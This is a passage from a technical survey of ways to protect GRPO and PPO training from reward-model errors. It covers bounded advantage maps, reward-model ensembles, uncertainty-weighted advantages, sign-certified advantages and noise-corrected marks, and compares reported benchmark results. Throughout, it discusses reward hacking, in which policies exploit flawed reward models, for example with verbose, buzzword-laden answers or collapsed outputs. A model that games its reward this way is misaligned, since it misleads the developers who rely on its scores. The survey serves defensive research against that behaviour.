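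Li and colleagues prove that, as the error in one score grows, no rule of this type can keep the outlier's advantage bounded without shrinking the other advantages to zero. Let the advantages be $A_i = (r_i - m)/d$, where $m$ is a centre that stays within fixed limits however large one error becomes, and $d$ is a scale shared by the whole group. If an error $\Delta$ is added to one score, that response's distance from the centre grows roughly as fast as $\Delta$, while the other distances stay bounded. If $d$ also stays bounded, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. To keep it bounded, $d$ must grow at least in proportion to $\Delta$, which shrinks the other advantages to zero.

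The MAD can also produce huge advantages when no score is wrong. In a group of three, it equals the smaller of the other two scores' distances from the median. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 2 therefore give the top response an advantage of 199, compared with 1.41 under GRPO.

An earlier paper from largely the same group, *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), tested a robust centre with the ordinary spread. The researchers trained pairs of models that criticise each other's answers to mathematics problems, and added noise to the rewards from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. Their method, ARE, gained between 0 and 1.6 points over GRPO in six comparisons on the 500 problems of MATH500. It gained up to 10 points on AMC23, where 10 points is only four problems. The description of the baseline does not make clear whether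 the two methods differed only in the centre. The proof would lead us to expect small gains, because a better centre does not restore the contrast that the inflated spread removes.

### Bounding each difference

The proof assumes that advantages are proportional to the raw differences from the centre. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by flattening large differences and leaving small ones almost unchanged. Their method, RoVR-GSPO, modifies group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one per token. RoVR-GSPO computes the advantage in three steps.

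First, the method computes a robust reference $m$. It splits the group's scores into blocks of nearly equal size and finds the centre of each block by minimising a loss that is quadratic for small distances and close to linear for large ones. The reference is the median of these centres, with a small correction to reduce its variance. Plain averages would be riskier, because one extreme score can distort a block's average.

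Next, it passes each difference $u = r_i - m$ through the bounded map

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}}.$$

The map preserves signs and order, and its output never exceeds $\kappa$ in size. A difference equal to $\kappa$ shrinks by 29%.

Finally, the method divides by the root mean square of the mapped differences:

$$A_i = \frac{\chi_\kappa(r_i - m)}{\sqrt{s_{\min}^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \chi_\kappa(r_j - m)^2}},$$

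where $s_{\min}$ is a small floor. The outlier enters this scale only after the map has limited it, so it can no longer inflate the scale without bound.

In a simple example with the median as the reference, $\kappa = 2$ and no floor, the differences in group C are 1, 0, 9, −2 and −3. The map turns these into 0.89, 0, 1.95, −1.41 and −1.66. Dividing by their root mean square of 1.37 gives advantages of 0.65, 0, 1.43, −1.03 and −1.21. The wrongly scored response still has the largest advantage, but the others keep most of their contrast. Raising the wrong score from 10 to 100 changes no advantage by more than about 0.02.

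The rule does not help with near-ties. In group B the differences are so small compared with $\kappa$ that the map leaves them unchanged, and the division then scales them up to the same advantages as in GRPO. A larger $s_{\min}$ would prevent this, but the recorded value of 0.001 is far below group B's spread.

### Tests of RoVR-GSPO

Li and colleagues tested the bounded map on the same 5,000 groups of 16 saved scores in which GRPO lost nearly all contrast after an artificial error. The table shows how much of the original contrast between the other responses remained. Error sizes are in multiples of the standard deviation of all the scores.

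| Size of error | GRPO | Robust reference only | Robust reference and bounded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.5% | – | 52.9% |
| 16 | 3.6% | 3.5% | 52.0% |

The larger error moved the group's mean by about seven times the typical spread within a group, but it moved the robust reference by about 0.4 times that spread. Without the bounded map, however, the robust reference preserved no more contrast than GRPO, as the proof implies.

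The map did less to reduce the advantage of the wrongly scored response itself. The test used $\kappa = 1$, about six times the typical within-group spread. The reported figures imply an advantage of roughly 3.2 for the outlier, not far below GRPO's upper bound of 3.9 for groups of 16. The method's guaranteed bound, $\sqrt{K}$, is slightly looser than GRPO's $\sqrt{K-1}$. At this setting, the map mainly protects what the policy learns from the other 15 responses.

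Li and colleagues trained policies on mathematics without adding artificial errors to the scores. RoVR-GSPO beat GSPO on average in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and type of reward. With scores from the learned reward model InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, the mean gain across five benchmarks was 4.0 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.0 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. With rule-based rewards, the gains were 2.1 and 1.3 points.

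Only part of this improvement comes from the treatment of scores. RoVR-GSPO also changes how GSPO combines the probability ratios of a response's tokens, replacing their average on a logarithmic scale with a robust estimate. That change has nothing to do with reward-model errors. For Qwen trained on the learned reward model's scores, Li and colleagues tested each part separately:

| Change from GSPO | Mean gain over five benchmarks |
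|---|---|
| Robust reference and bounded map only | 1.0 |
| Robust token ratios only | 2.2 |
| Both | 4.0 |

The first row is weak evidence. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on AIME 2025, which is one problem out of 30, and by 2.1 on the Gaokao benchmark. It barely changed on MATH500, stayed the same on AMC23 and fell by 0.6 on MinervaMath. The full method also increased the word overlap between generated and reference summaries of government reports, but those results come from single runs and do not separate the effects of the two parts.

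### Bounding the scores before computing advantages

Stronger evidence for bounded scores comes from PPO. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the gap between a response's score and the score of a reference response through the logistic function:

$$r' = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reference response comes from the model before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, $r'$ is the probability that an annotator would prefer the new response to the reference. $r'$ rises quickly near $r = r_{\text{ref}}$ and flattens at higher scores, where Fu and colleagues expect more reward hacking.

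In one experiment, Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO and a learned reward model on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained on raw scores collapsed to a length-controlled win rate of 0.1% against the starting model, while the policy trained on bounded scores reached 70.8%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean did not help, perhaps because those limits rise with the policy's scores.

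The method did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly prevented the later collapse, which gives developers more time to stop training. The effect was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to a more stable value network, and GRPO has no value network.

GRPO's normalisation may also undo part of the flattening. If all the responses in a group beat the reference by 4 to 6 points, their bounded scores lie between 0.982 and 0.998. Dividing by the spread makes these small differences large again. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that earned a bonus for predicting their next observation. The prediction scores stayed between 0 and 1, but normalisation over up to 200 steps produced advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. RoVR-GSPO also divides after bounding, so in both methods bounding the scores does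 not by itself guarantee small advantages.

### Choosing where to flatten

The constant $\kappa$ determines which differences the map treats as too large to trust. With a very large $\kappa$, the map does nothing and outliers regain their influence. With a very small one, only the sign of each difference survives. Li and colleagues show that the distortion is at most

$$|\chi_\kappa(u) - u| \le \frac{|u|^3}{2\kappa^2},$$

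so differences well below $\kappa$ stay almost intact.

With a fixed $\kappa$, the advantages depend on the reward model's scale, unlike in GRPO. If a different reward model gave scores 10 times as large for group A, the best and second-best responses would get advantages of 1.13 and 1.11 with $\kappa = 2$, although the first is much better. Developers therefore need to choose $\kappa$ again for each reward model, and perhaps during training as the spread of scores changes.

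*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bounded map but estimates the scale from the scores instead of fixing $\kappa$. It fits one scale to all the groups in a batch, while each group keeps its own centre. If all scores are equally reliable, no advantage exceeds 1. The method doesn't divide by each group's spread afterwards, so a group with nearly tied scores gets small advantages when other groups in the batch have a much wider spread. Sharing the scale assumes that a score gap means the same thing on different prompts. The experiments also weight scores by reliability, so they don't show how much the shared scale contributes.

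A bounded map reduces the contrast among truly excellent responses, whatever scale developers choose. Suppose a group has correct scores of 10, 6, 1, −1 and −2. GRPO gives the top two responses advantages of 1.59 and 0.71. With the median as reference and $\kappa = 2$, they get 1.26 and 1.20, so the policy learns almost nothing about what makes the best response better than the second-best. In the ARE paper, Li and colleagues warn that aggressive down-weighting "may suppress rare yet genuine signals".

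*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives rare high scores more weight. In a group of $N$ responses, a score level that only one response reaches counts $N$ times as much per unit of score as a level that all of them reach. This helps a policy learn from rare successes, but in group C it would increase the influence of the wrong score.

### What a small group can guarantee

Robust estimates depend on a majority of good scores, and small groups leave little room for error. RoVR-GSPO's reference needs this majority twice, among the blocks and among the scores within each usable block. If $q$ blocks may be entirely wrong and each of the others may contain up to $s$ wrong scores, a group must have at least

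$$K \ge (2q+1)(2s+1)$$

responses. Even with $q = s = 1$, this requires nine, so a group of eight cannot have both kinds of protection. If all eight scores form one block, up to three wrong scores remain a minority, as with a plain median.

Simulations by Li and colleagues suggest that the blocks add little when errors are scattered. They drew 128 values around a true centre of 0 and shifted 16 of them by 8. When the shifted values were spread evenly across the blocks, the typical error of the estimated centre was 1.01 for the mean, 0.27 for RoVR and 0.27 for a robust centre without blocks. The blocks helped only when all the shifted values fell into the same block, which reduced RoVR's error to 0.12 while the error without blocks stayed at 0.27. Responses to one prompt have no natural blocks, and most groups have far fewer than 128 responses.

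Assuming that most scores are accurate is also unwise when errors have a common cause. If a reward model overrates long answers by 2 points and five of the eight answers in a group are long, the median can rise enough that good short answers score below it.

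## Down-weighting scores the reward model is unsure of

A bounded map flattens every large difference, whether the response is excellent or the reward model has badly misjudged it. Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the score, so several methods estimate how reliable each score is and give doubtful scores less weight.

These methods assume that the reward model is more reliable on some responses than on others. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired responses written during training with responses from the initial policy, and checked whether the proxy and gold reward models preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only tokens that were plausible given the proxy's training data, but on only 58.1% when they contained implausible tokens.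 Responses with implausible tokens became more common as training went on.

A rule can use a reliability estimate as a penalty or as a weight. A penalty lowers an unreliable score, so training steers the policy away from that response. A weight shrinks the response's advantage towards zero, so training changes its probability little. The choice matters most when the unreliable score is already low, because a penalty then makes training reduce the response's probability more, while a weight makes the reduction smaller.

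### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models have learned from the same comparisons and still disagree about a response, the comparisons probably say little about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They tested three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that the members give to one response:

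- *Mean optimisation* uses the average score.
- *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score.
- *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* (UWO) uses the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores.

Averaging the scores still passes on part of any member's overestimate. Using the lowest score avoids this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. Despite its name, UWO is a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

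Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \frac{e^{-r_1/\beta} + \dots + e^{-r_k/\beta}}{k}.$$

The derivation treats the members' scores as a probability distribution $p$ over the true score. An imagined adversary may replace $p$ with a more pessimistic distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The adversary therefore minimises $\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \Vert p)$. If $Q^*$ is the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, this cost can be rewritten as

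$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \Vert Q^*) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The first term is zero when $Q = Q^*$, which leaves the formula above.

When $\beta$ is very large, changing $p$ costs the adversary too much and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst case. In between, a series expansion gives

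$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \dots,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores. The first two terms are UWO with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, and they are exact if the scores follow a normal curve.

If $\beta$ is also the coefficient of the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, the harmonic mean of the factors $e^{r_i/\beta}$ that the members would apply separately. One small factor can keep a harmonic mean low, so a low score from one member can keep a response's probability low. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that leads to the ordinary mean of these factors, in which case disagreement raises the effective score. Pessimism is therefore an extra assumption, which makes sense if the policy is likely to favour overrated responses.

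### A small example

Suppose five reward models agree on four of the responses in group C. On the third response, four models give the correct score of 0 and one gives 10. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 0 and the variance is 16. The table compares the exact formula with its two-term approximation.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
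| 10 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | −6 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | −78 |

With the mean, the third response scores 2 and ties with the best one. With the worst case, it scores 0, and the group becomes identical to group A. UWO with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives it −6, well below the worst response's −2. This wrongly low score lowers the group's mean to −1.2, which gives the second-worst response a small positive deviation.

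The exact formula never falls below the lowest member's score, but the approximation can. Hahami and colleagues show this problem in an ensemble of ten where eight members rate a suspect response highly and two do not. They still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores. Small ensembles also make the variance hard to estimate. With five members, the estimate has a typical relative error of 71%.

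The right strength for the penalty is also uncertain. Coste and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best when they sampled many responses and kept the highest-scoring one. This corresponds to $\beta = 1$, but their PPO runs often used a KL coefficient of 0.01. Setting $\beta$ to 0.01 would make $\lambda$ equal to 50, and the third response would score −798. Hahami and colleagues set the two coefficients equal for simplicity but note that they can differ.

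Using the worst-case score, the lowest of the five, requires no such choice, but it uses the scores less efficiently. If all five members have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, taking the minimum lowers every score by the same amount on average, and subtracting the group mean removes that shift. The remaining noise is about 50% larger than with the average of the five scores.

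### How well ensembles work

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They flipped 25% of the proxies' training labels in half of the comparison to imitate annotator disagreement. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. The worst-case and UWO rules showed no reward hacking in these tests, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

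In PPO training, worst-case optimisation and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) reduced reward hacking but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with almost no loss of quality. Training with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on an ensemble of $n$ reward models approaches the best policy at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as $n$ grows, but approaches a biased policy if the models share an error.

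### Estimating reliability from the training data

Running several reward models takes a lot of memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a single reward model and measure how unfamiliar each response is. A reward model computes its score as $r = w^\top h + b$, where the vector $h$ contains the response's *features*, the numbers in the model's last layer, and the *head* $(w, b)$ turns them into a score. The uncertainty is

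$$U = c\,\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i} h_i h_i^\top,$$

where the sum covers the responses in the reward model's training data and $c$ is a constant. Here $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps $M$ invertible. The uncertainty is small if the training data contained many responses with similar features, and large if they contained few.

AdvPO trains the policy against the most pessimistic reward head within a region around the learned one. It uses the same pessimistic head for all responses, so it is less cautious than penalising each response for its own uncertainty. It also measures the policy's score relative to acceptable reference responses, so that the pessimism does not stop the policy from improving.

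In judgements that combined GPT-4 with human labels, AdvPO beat plain PPO 75% to 18% on summaries and 31% to 20% on dialogue, with ties making up the rest. It beat a UWO-style ensemble of three smaller reward models 77% to 20% on summaries and 43% to 30.5% on dialogue. The reference responses may explain much of the success on summaries. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full version 17% to 74%, almost the same margin as plain PPO. PPO with reference responses lost to the full version by only 39% to 55%.

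Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, works on single tokens. They add a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token of the responses in its training data. If a token's predicted probability is below a threshold, BSPO assigns it the lowest possible value, and training steers the policy away from it. Other tokens keep their normal values.

BSPO reached the highest gold scores with proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and its scores kept rising during training. Ensembles of four reward models still led to reward hacking. However, BSPO gives the policy no way to learn good responses that are unfamiliar. AdvPO and BSPO also need the reward model's training data, which developers who use someone else's reward model often do not have.

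### Calibrated intervals and reliability weights

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's uncertainty to weight GRPO's advantage. Its method, UARM, first trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating a response might receive. The median serves as the score. The other quantiles show where the rating is likely to lie, and wide gaps between them indicate an uncertain prediction.

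Predicted quantiles can be too narrow, so UARM calibrates them on a held-out fifth of the training data. For each held-out response, it tries the narrowest single gap between neighbouring quantiles, then the narrowest block of two adjacent gaps, and so on until the block contains the actual rating. It then sets $\hat m$ to the number of gaps that is enough for about 90% of these responses. The prediction interval for a new response is its narrowest block of $\hat m$ adjacent gaps.

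This procedure guarantees that the interval contains the rating at least 90% of the time, on average, if new responses resemble the held-out ones. Policy training gradually breaks this condition, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift in the responses may make the intervals less reliable. The guarantee is therefore weakest for responses unlike the held-out ones, where the reward model's scores are also least trustworthy.

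During policy training, UARM converts the width $\varphi_i$ of each interval into a noise variance:

$$n_i = \left(\frac{\varphi_i}{z}\right)^2,$$

where $z$ is about 1.64 for 90% intervals. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a 90% interval of width $2z\sigma$, so this formula makes the noise variance four times too large if the errors are normal. The next step splits the variance of the group's scores, $s^2$, into signal and noise:

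$$v = \max(0,\; s^2 - \bar n) + \zeta,$$

where $\bar n$ is the average noise variance in the group and $\zeta$ is a tiny constant. The advantage becomes

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{v}{v + n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

The first factor is the reliability weight, which is signal divided by signal plus noise. It is close to 1 when the score's uncertainty is low and close to 0 when it is very high.

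UARM handles near-ties better than GRPO. Suppose every score has a noise standard deviation of 0.1. In group B the noise variance of 0.01 is far larger than the observed variance of 0.0002, so the signal is practically zero and the policy barely changes. When all scores are equally noisy, as here, the rule multiplies GRPO's advantage by $\sqrt{v}/s$ (ignoring $\zeta$), which shrinks as noise makes up more of the group's spread. Pan and colleagues say that the rule reduces to GRPO in this case, but this factor is a useful difference.

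### The verbose answer

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. Of the four responses, a concise, useful one scores 8, and a long, repetitive one with bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so GRPO gives the concise response an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66, close to the maximum of 1.73 for a group of four.

According to Pan and colleagues, the verbose answer has a wide interval, so UARM reduces its advantage to nearly zero. They give no widths, so we illustrate the rule with an assumed noise variance of 100 for the verbose answer and 1 for each of the others. The reported advantages imply a group variance of about 44, of which UARM would treat about 18 as signal. The verbose answer's weight is then 0.15, and its advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.40.

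The good response's advantage stays negative, moving from −0.15 to −0.22, because UARM still subtracts the unweighted mean of 9, which the inflated score has raised. A reliability weight between 0 and 1 can shrink an advantage but can't correct its sign. If the mean used the same weights, it would be 6.1 and the good response would have a positive advantage. Tian and colleagues' STAR-GRPO does something similar, using reliability weights to estimate the centre and scale before it computes any advantage.

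One very uncertain score can also stop the policy from learning from any of the four responses. If the verbose answer's noise variance were above 173, the average noise variance would exceed the group's variance and the signal would drop to almost zero. With the printed formula, an interval about 22 points wide would make the answer's noise variance that high.

### What UARM's results measure

Pan and colleagues report only how well UARM predicts scores, although they state in the abstract that it reduces reward hacking and improves alignment. They leave tests of policy training to future work. For each method, they ranked the test responses by the method's uncertainty and checked its predictions for the most confident half. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

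| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The results suggest that the intervals identify trustworthy scores on familiar kinds of responses, but they don't show whether the intervals widen when a policy starts to exploit the reward model. UARM also needs numerical ratings for training and calibration, so it can't be used directly on a dataset that only records which response people preferred.

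*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) provides some evidence from policy training. Its reward model also predicts a distribution for each score, but training subtracts an uncertainty penalty instead of weighting the advantages. The penalty reduced reward hacking and improved the final policy.

### How easily a sign could flip

Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, needs only the reward model's head and the features of the current responses. It builds on Dr. GRPO, so a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

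Let $\bar h$ be the mean of the features in a group. Because the score is linear in the features, the advantage of response $j$ is

$$A_j = w^\top (h_j - \bar h).$$

If the head changes from $w$ to $w + \delta$, the advantage changes by $\delta^\top(h_j - \bar h)$. For a change of length $\epsilon$, this is at most $\epsilon \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert$, which happens when $\delta$ points along $h_j - \bar h$ or directly against it. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

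$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

Ono and colleagues call $\Delta_j$ the *certified sign-preservation radius*. A response with an advantage of 2 at a feature distance of 4 has a radius of 0.5. A more unusual response with an advantage of 8 at a distance of 40 has a radius of only 0.2. Its score is more extreme, but a small change in the head affects it much more.

The radius also equals $\lVert w \rVert$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between $w$ and $h_j - \bar h$, so it depends on the direction of the deviation in features and not on its length. An unusual response counts as fragile if it differs from the others mostly in ways that barely affect the score. If its features differ mainly along $w$, its score counts as robust even when the scoring error is huge.

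SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst value over all heads within a distance $\epsilon$ of the current one:

$$\tilde A_j = \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right) A_j .$$

The method sets $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of the responses in each batch, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, have a radius below $\epsilon$. These responses get negative weights, which Ono and colleagues do not clip at zero, so training makes one of these responses less likely when its advantage is positive and more likely when its advantage is negative.

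### What the reversed pushes do

We can illustrate this with group C by inventing features for its responses. Suppose the wrongly scored response lies far from the others in a direction that doesn't affect the score, and that $\epsilon$ is 0.25.

| Response in group C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage in Dr. GRPO | 0 | −1 | +8 | −3 | −4 |
| Feature distance from the mean | 10.0 | 10.0 | 40.8 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
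| Radius | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| SignCert-PO | ±2.5 | +1.5 | −2.2 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| SignCert-PO with weights clipped at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.3 |

The push on the wrongly scored response changes from +8 to −2.2, and the second-best response becomes more likely again. This result is much better than Dr. GRPO's, but it depends on the invented distances. The wrongly scored response doesn't have the smallest radius in its group, because it also shifts the mean of the features towards itself. This increases every other response's distance from the mean and makes the whole group look fragile.

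The entry for the first response reveals a weakness. We can rewrite the weighted advantage as

$$\tilde A_j = A_j - \operatorname{sign}(A_j)\,\epsilon\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert .$$

When $A_j$ is close to zero, the second term is still full-sized, so a response just above the mean gets a push of about −2.5 and one just below it about +2.5. If the responses in group B also had feature distances of 10, the same $\epsilon$ would turn Dr. GRPO's harmless advantages of ±0.02 into pushes of about 2.5 in the opposite direction. Clipping the weights at zero would instead leave the policy unchanged.

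Reversing a push helps only if the reward model has the sign wrong more than half the time. For a near-tie, the sign is close to random, so the reversed pushes mostly add noise. An experiment with clipped weights would show whether the reversals contribute to the method's results.

### SignCert-PO against the other methods

Ono and colleagues trained policies on TL;DR summarisation and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Each proxy reward model was the same size as the policy, except in the ensembles, which used three smaller models. The table shows the gold win rate, the percentage of prompts on which the gold model rated the policy's response above a reference response.

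| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | UWO ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
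| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six rows. In the remaining row, BSPO's win rate is 78.3 and SignCert-PO's is 66.0, no better than Dr. GRPO's. In three of the five rows where SignCert-PO wins, it leads the next-best method by at most 3 points, and some of the baseline results come from a single run.

The largest gain, with Pythia 1B, comes mainly from avoiding a collapse. Dr. GRPO reached a win rate of 55.8 during training before falling to 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.0. The proxy's agreement with the gold model on the policy's own responses dropped towards 50%, or chance, under Dr. GRPO but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO. The improvement does not seem to be specific to the gold model, because with an unrelated judge, Gemma-3-27B, the policy's summary won 43.7% of the time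 for SignCert-PO, 25.1% for AdvPO and 13.3% for Dr. GRPO.

The poor results for ensembles conflict with those of Coste and colleagues. With Pythia 1B, UWO left the policy worse than before training, and one of the policy's sample summaries mostly repeats the word "help". Using three full-sized reward models did not improve the result. The two studies used different models, ensemble sizes and training settings, so the cause of the conflict is unclear. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code, which may have put these methods at a disadvantage.

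SignCert-PO needs almost no extra computation, because the reward model already produces the features when it scores a response. The table shows the average time per training step on eight GPUs.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 7.5 s | 10.7 s |
| UWO ensemble | 7.5 s | 10.8 s |
| BSPO | 9.9 s | 13.4 s |
| AdvPO | 10.9 s | 16.3 s |
| SignCert-PO | 7.5 s | 10.8 s |

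The ensemble is as fast as SignCert-PO, but it has to keep several reward models in memory.

### Where the method fails

SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With Pythia 1B and a coefficient of 0.001, the gold score collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO. With coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better.

It also needs careful tuning. With Pythia 1B, the win rate was 60.0 when 40% of the responses in each batch had negative weights, but only 20.3 when 10% did, about the same as Dr. GRPO. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, 10% was the best setting, and 40% lowered the win rate to 60.1, below Dr. GRPO's 66.9. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, but a developer has no gold model and would have to guess the settings or pay for human judgements.

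The benefit is largest when the reward model has little training data. With Pythia 1B and 20 times as many comparisons (about 2.3 million), Dr. GRPO reached 64.1, while the best of six SignCert-PO settings reached 56.1. Ono and colleagues attribute the weaker results at this size to the reward model overfitting. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses is an alternative to weighting. In their experiments, it raised Dr. GRPO's win rate from 21.0 to 57.6 but SignCert-PO's only from 60.0 to 62.3.

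The radius does measure how sensitive a sign is to changes in the reward model. When Ono and colleagues added random noise to all of the reward model's parameters, not just the head, responses with a larger radius kept their signs more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But a sign can be stable and still wrong. Ono and colleagues note that the method targets only errors in sign, not in size.

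Most of the improvement seems to come from down-weighting small advantages rather than unusual responses. When Ono and colleagues sorted responses into groups by weight, the size of the advantage varied strongly between the groups, while the feature distance varied little. They also tested a version that bases the weight only on the size of the advantage. With Pythia 1B, it reached a win rate of 54.3, a gain over Dr. GRPO of 33 points, compared with 39 for SignCert-PO. Because this version gives the most weight to the largest advantages, it would give the wrongly scored response in group C more relative influence than Dr. GRPO does.

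## Correcting for a known error rate

Correcting for a known error rate requires only one or two numbers that describe how often the verdicts are wrong, whereas reliability weights require an estimate of how far to trust each score. If a checker accepts one in ten wrong answers, the average effect of these errors on training is predictable, so a formula can subtract it even though nobody can tell which accepted answers are wrong.

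### Correcting right-or-wrong marks

Let $r^*$ be the mark an answer deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r$ be the mark it gets. The checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $p_+$, the *false-positive rate*, and rejects a correct one with probability $p_-$, the *false-negative rate*. On average, a wrong answer gets a mark of $p_+$ and a correct one gets $1-p_-$, so

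$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = p_+ + \gamma\, r^*, \qquad \gamma = 1 - p_+ - p_-.$$

Solving for $r^*$ gives the corrected mark

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - p_+}{\gamma},$$

whose average equals the true mark. With $p_+ = 0.1$ and $p_- = 0.2$, $\gamma$ is 0.7. An accepted answer then gets 1.29 instead of 1, and a rejected one gets −0.14 instead of 0. A wrong answer receives 1.29 a tenth of the time and −0.14 otherwise, which averages out to zero. The correction does not make any single mark more accurate, and it magnifies the noise along with the signal.

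If the same two rates apply to every response, the formula subtracts the same amount from each mark and divides by the same number. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shift, so in Dr. GRPO every advantage becomes $1/\gamma$ times as large, or 1.43 times in this example. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which has grown by the same factor, so its advantages do not change.

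Even in Dr. GRPO, a developer could get the same effect without knowing the error rates, by lowering the KL coefficient. As in GOPO, larger advantages make the gradient larger, but Adam largely cancels that increase. They also weaken the KL penalty, which in Dr. GRPO acts as if its coefficient were $\gamma\beta$ instead of $\beta$.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random flips multiply Dr. GRPO's average gradient by $\gamma$, and that the corrected marks restore it. They also prove that these marks alone do nothing in GRPO, so there they correct the spread as well. The flips add a predictable amount to the variance of the corrected marks, and the method subtracts it:

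$$v = \mathrm{Var}(\tilde r) - \frac{m\,p_-(1-p_-) + (1-m)\,p_+(1-p_+)}{\gamma^2},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the corrected marks in the group. The advantage is $(\tilde r_i - m)/\sqrt{v}$. Over many groups, $v$ averages out to the variance of the true marks, but in a small group it can even be negative. The method therefore replaces very small or negative values with a small positive floor.

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems to estimate the error rates of a reward model. They introduced errors into half of the correct solutions, by changing numbers in mathematics or adding bugs to code, and counted a solution as accepted if its score was positive. The table shows the rates they found.

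| Reward model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
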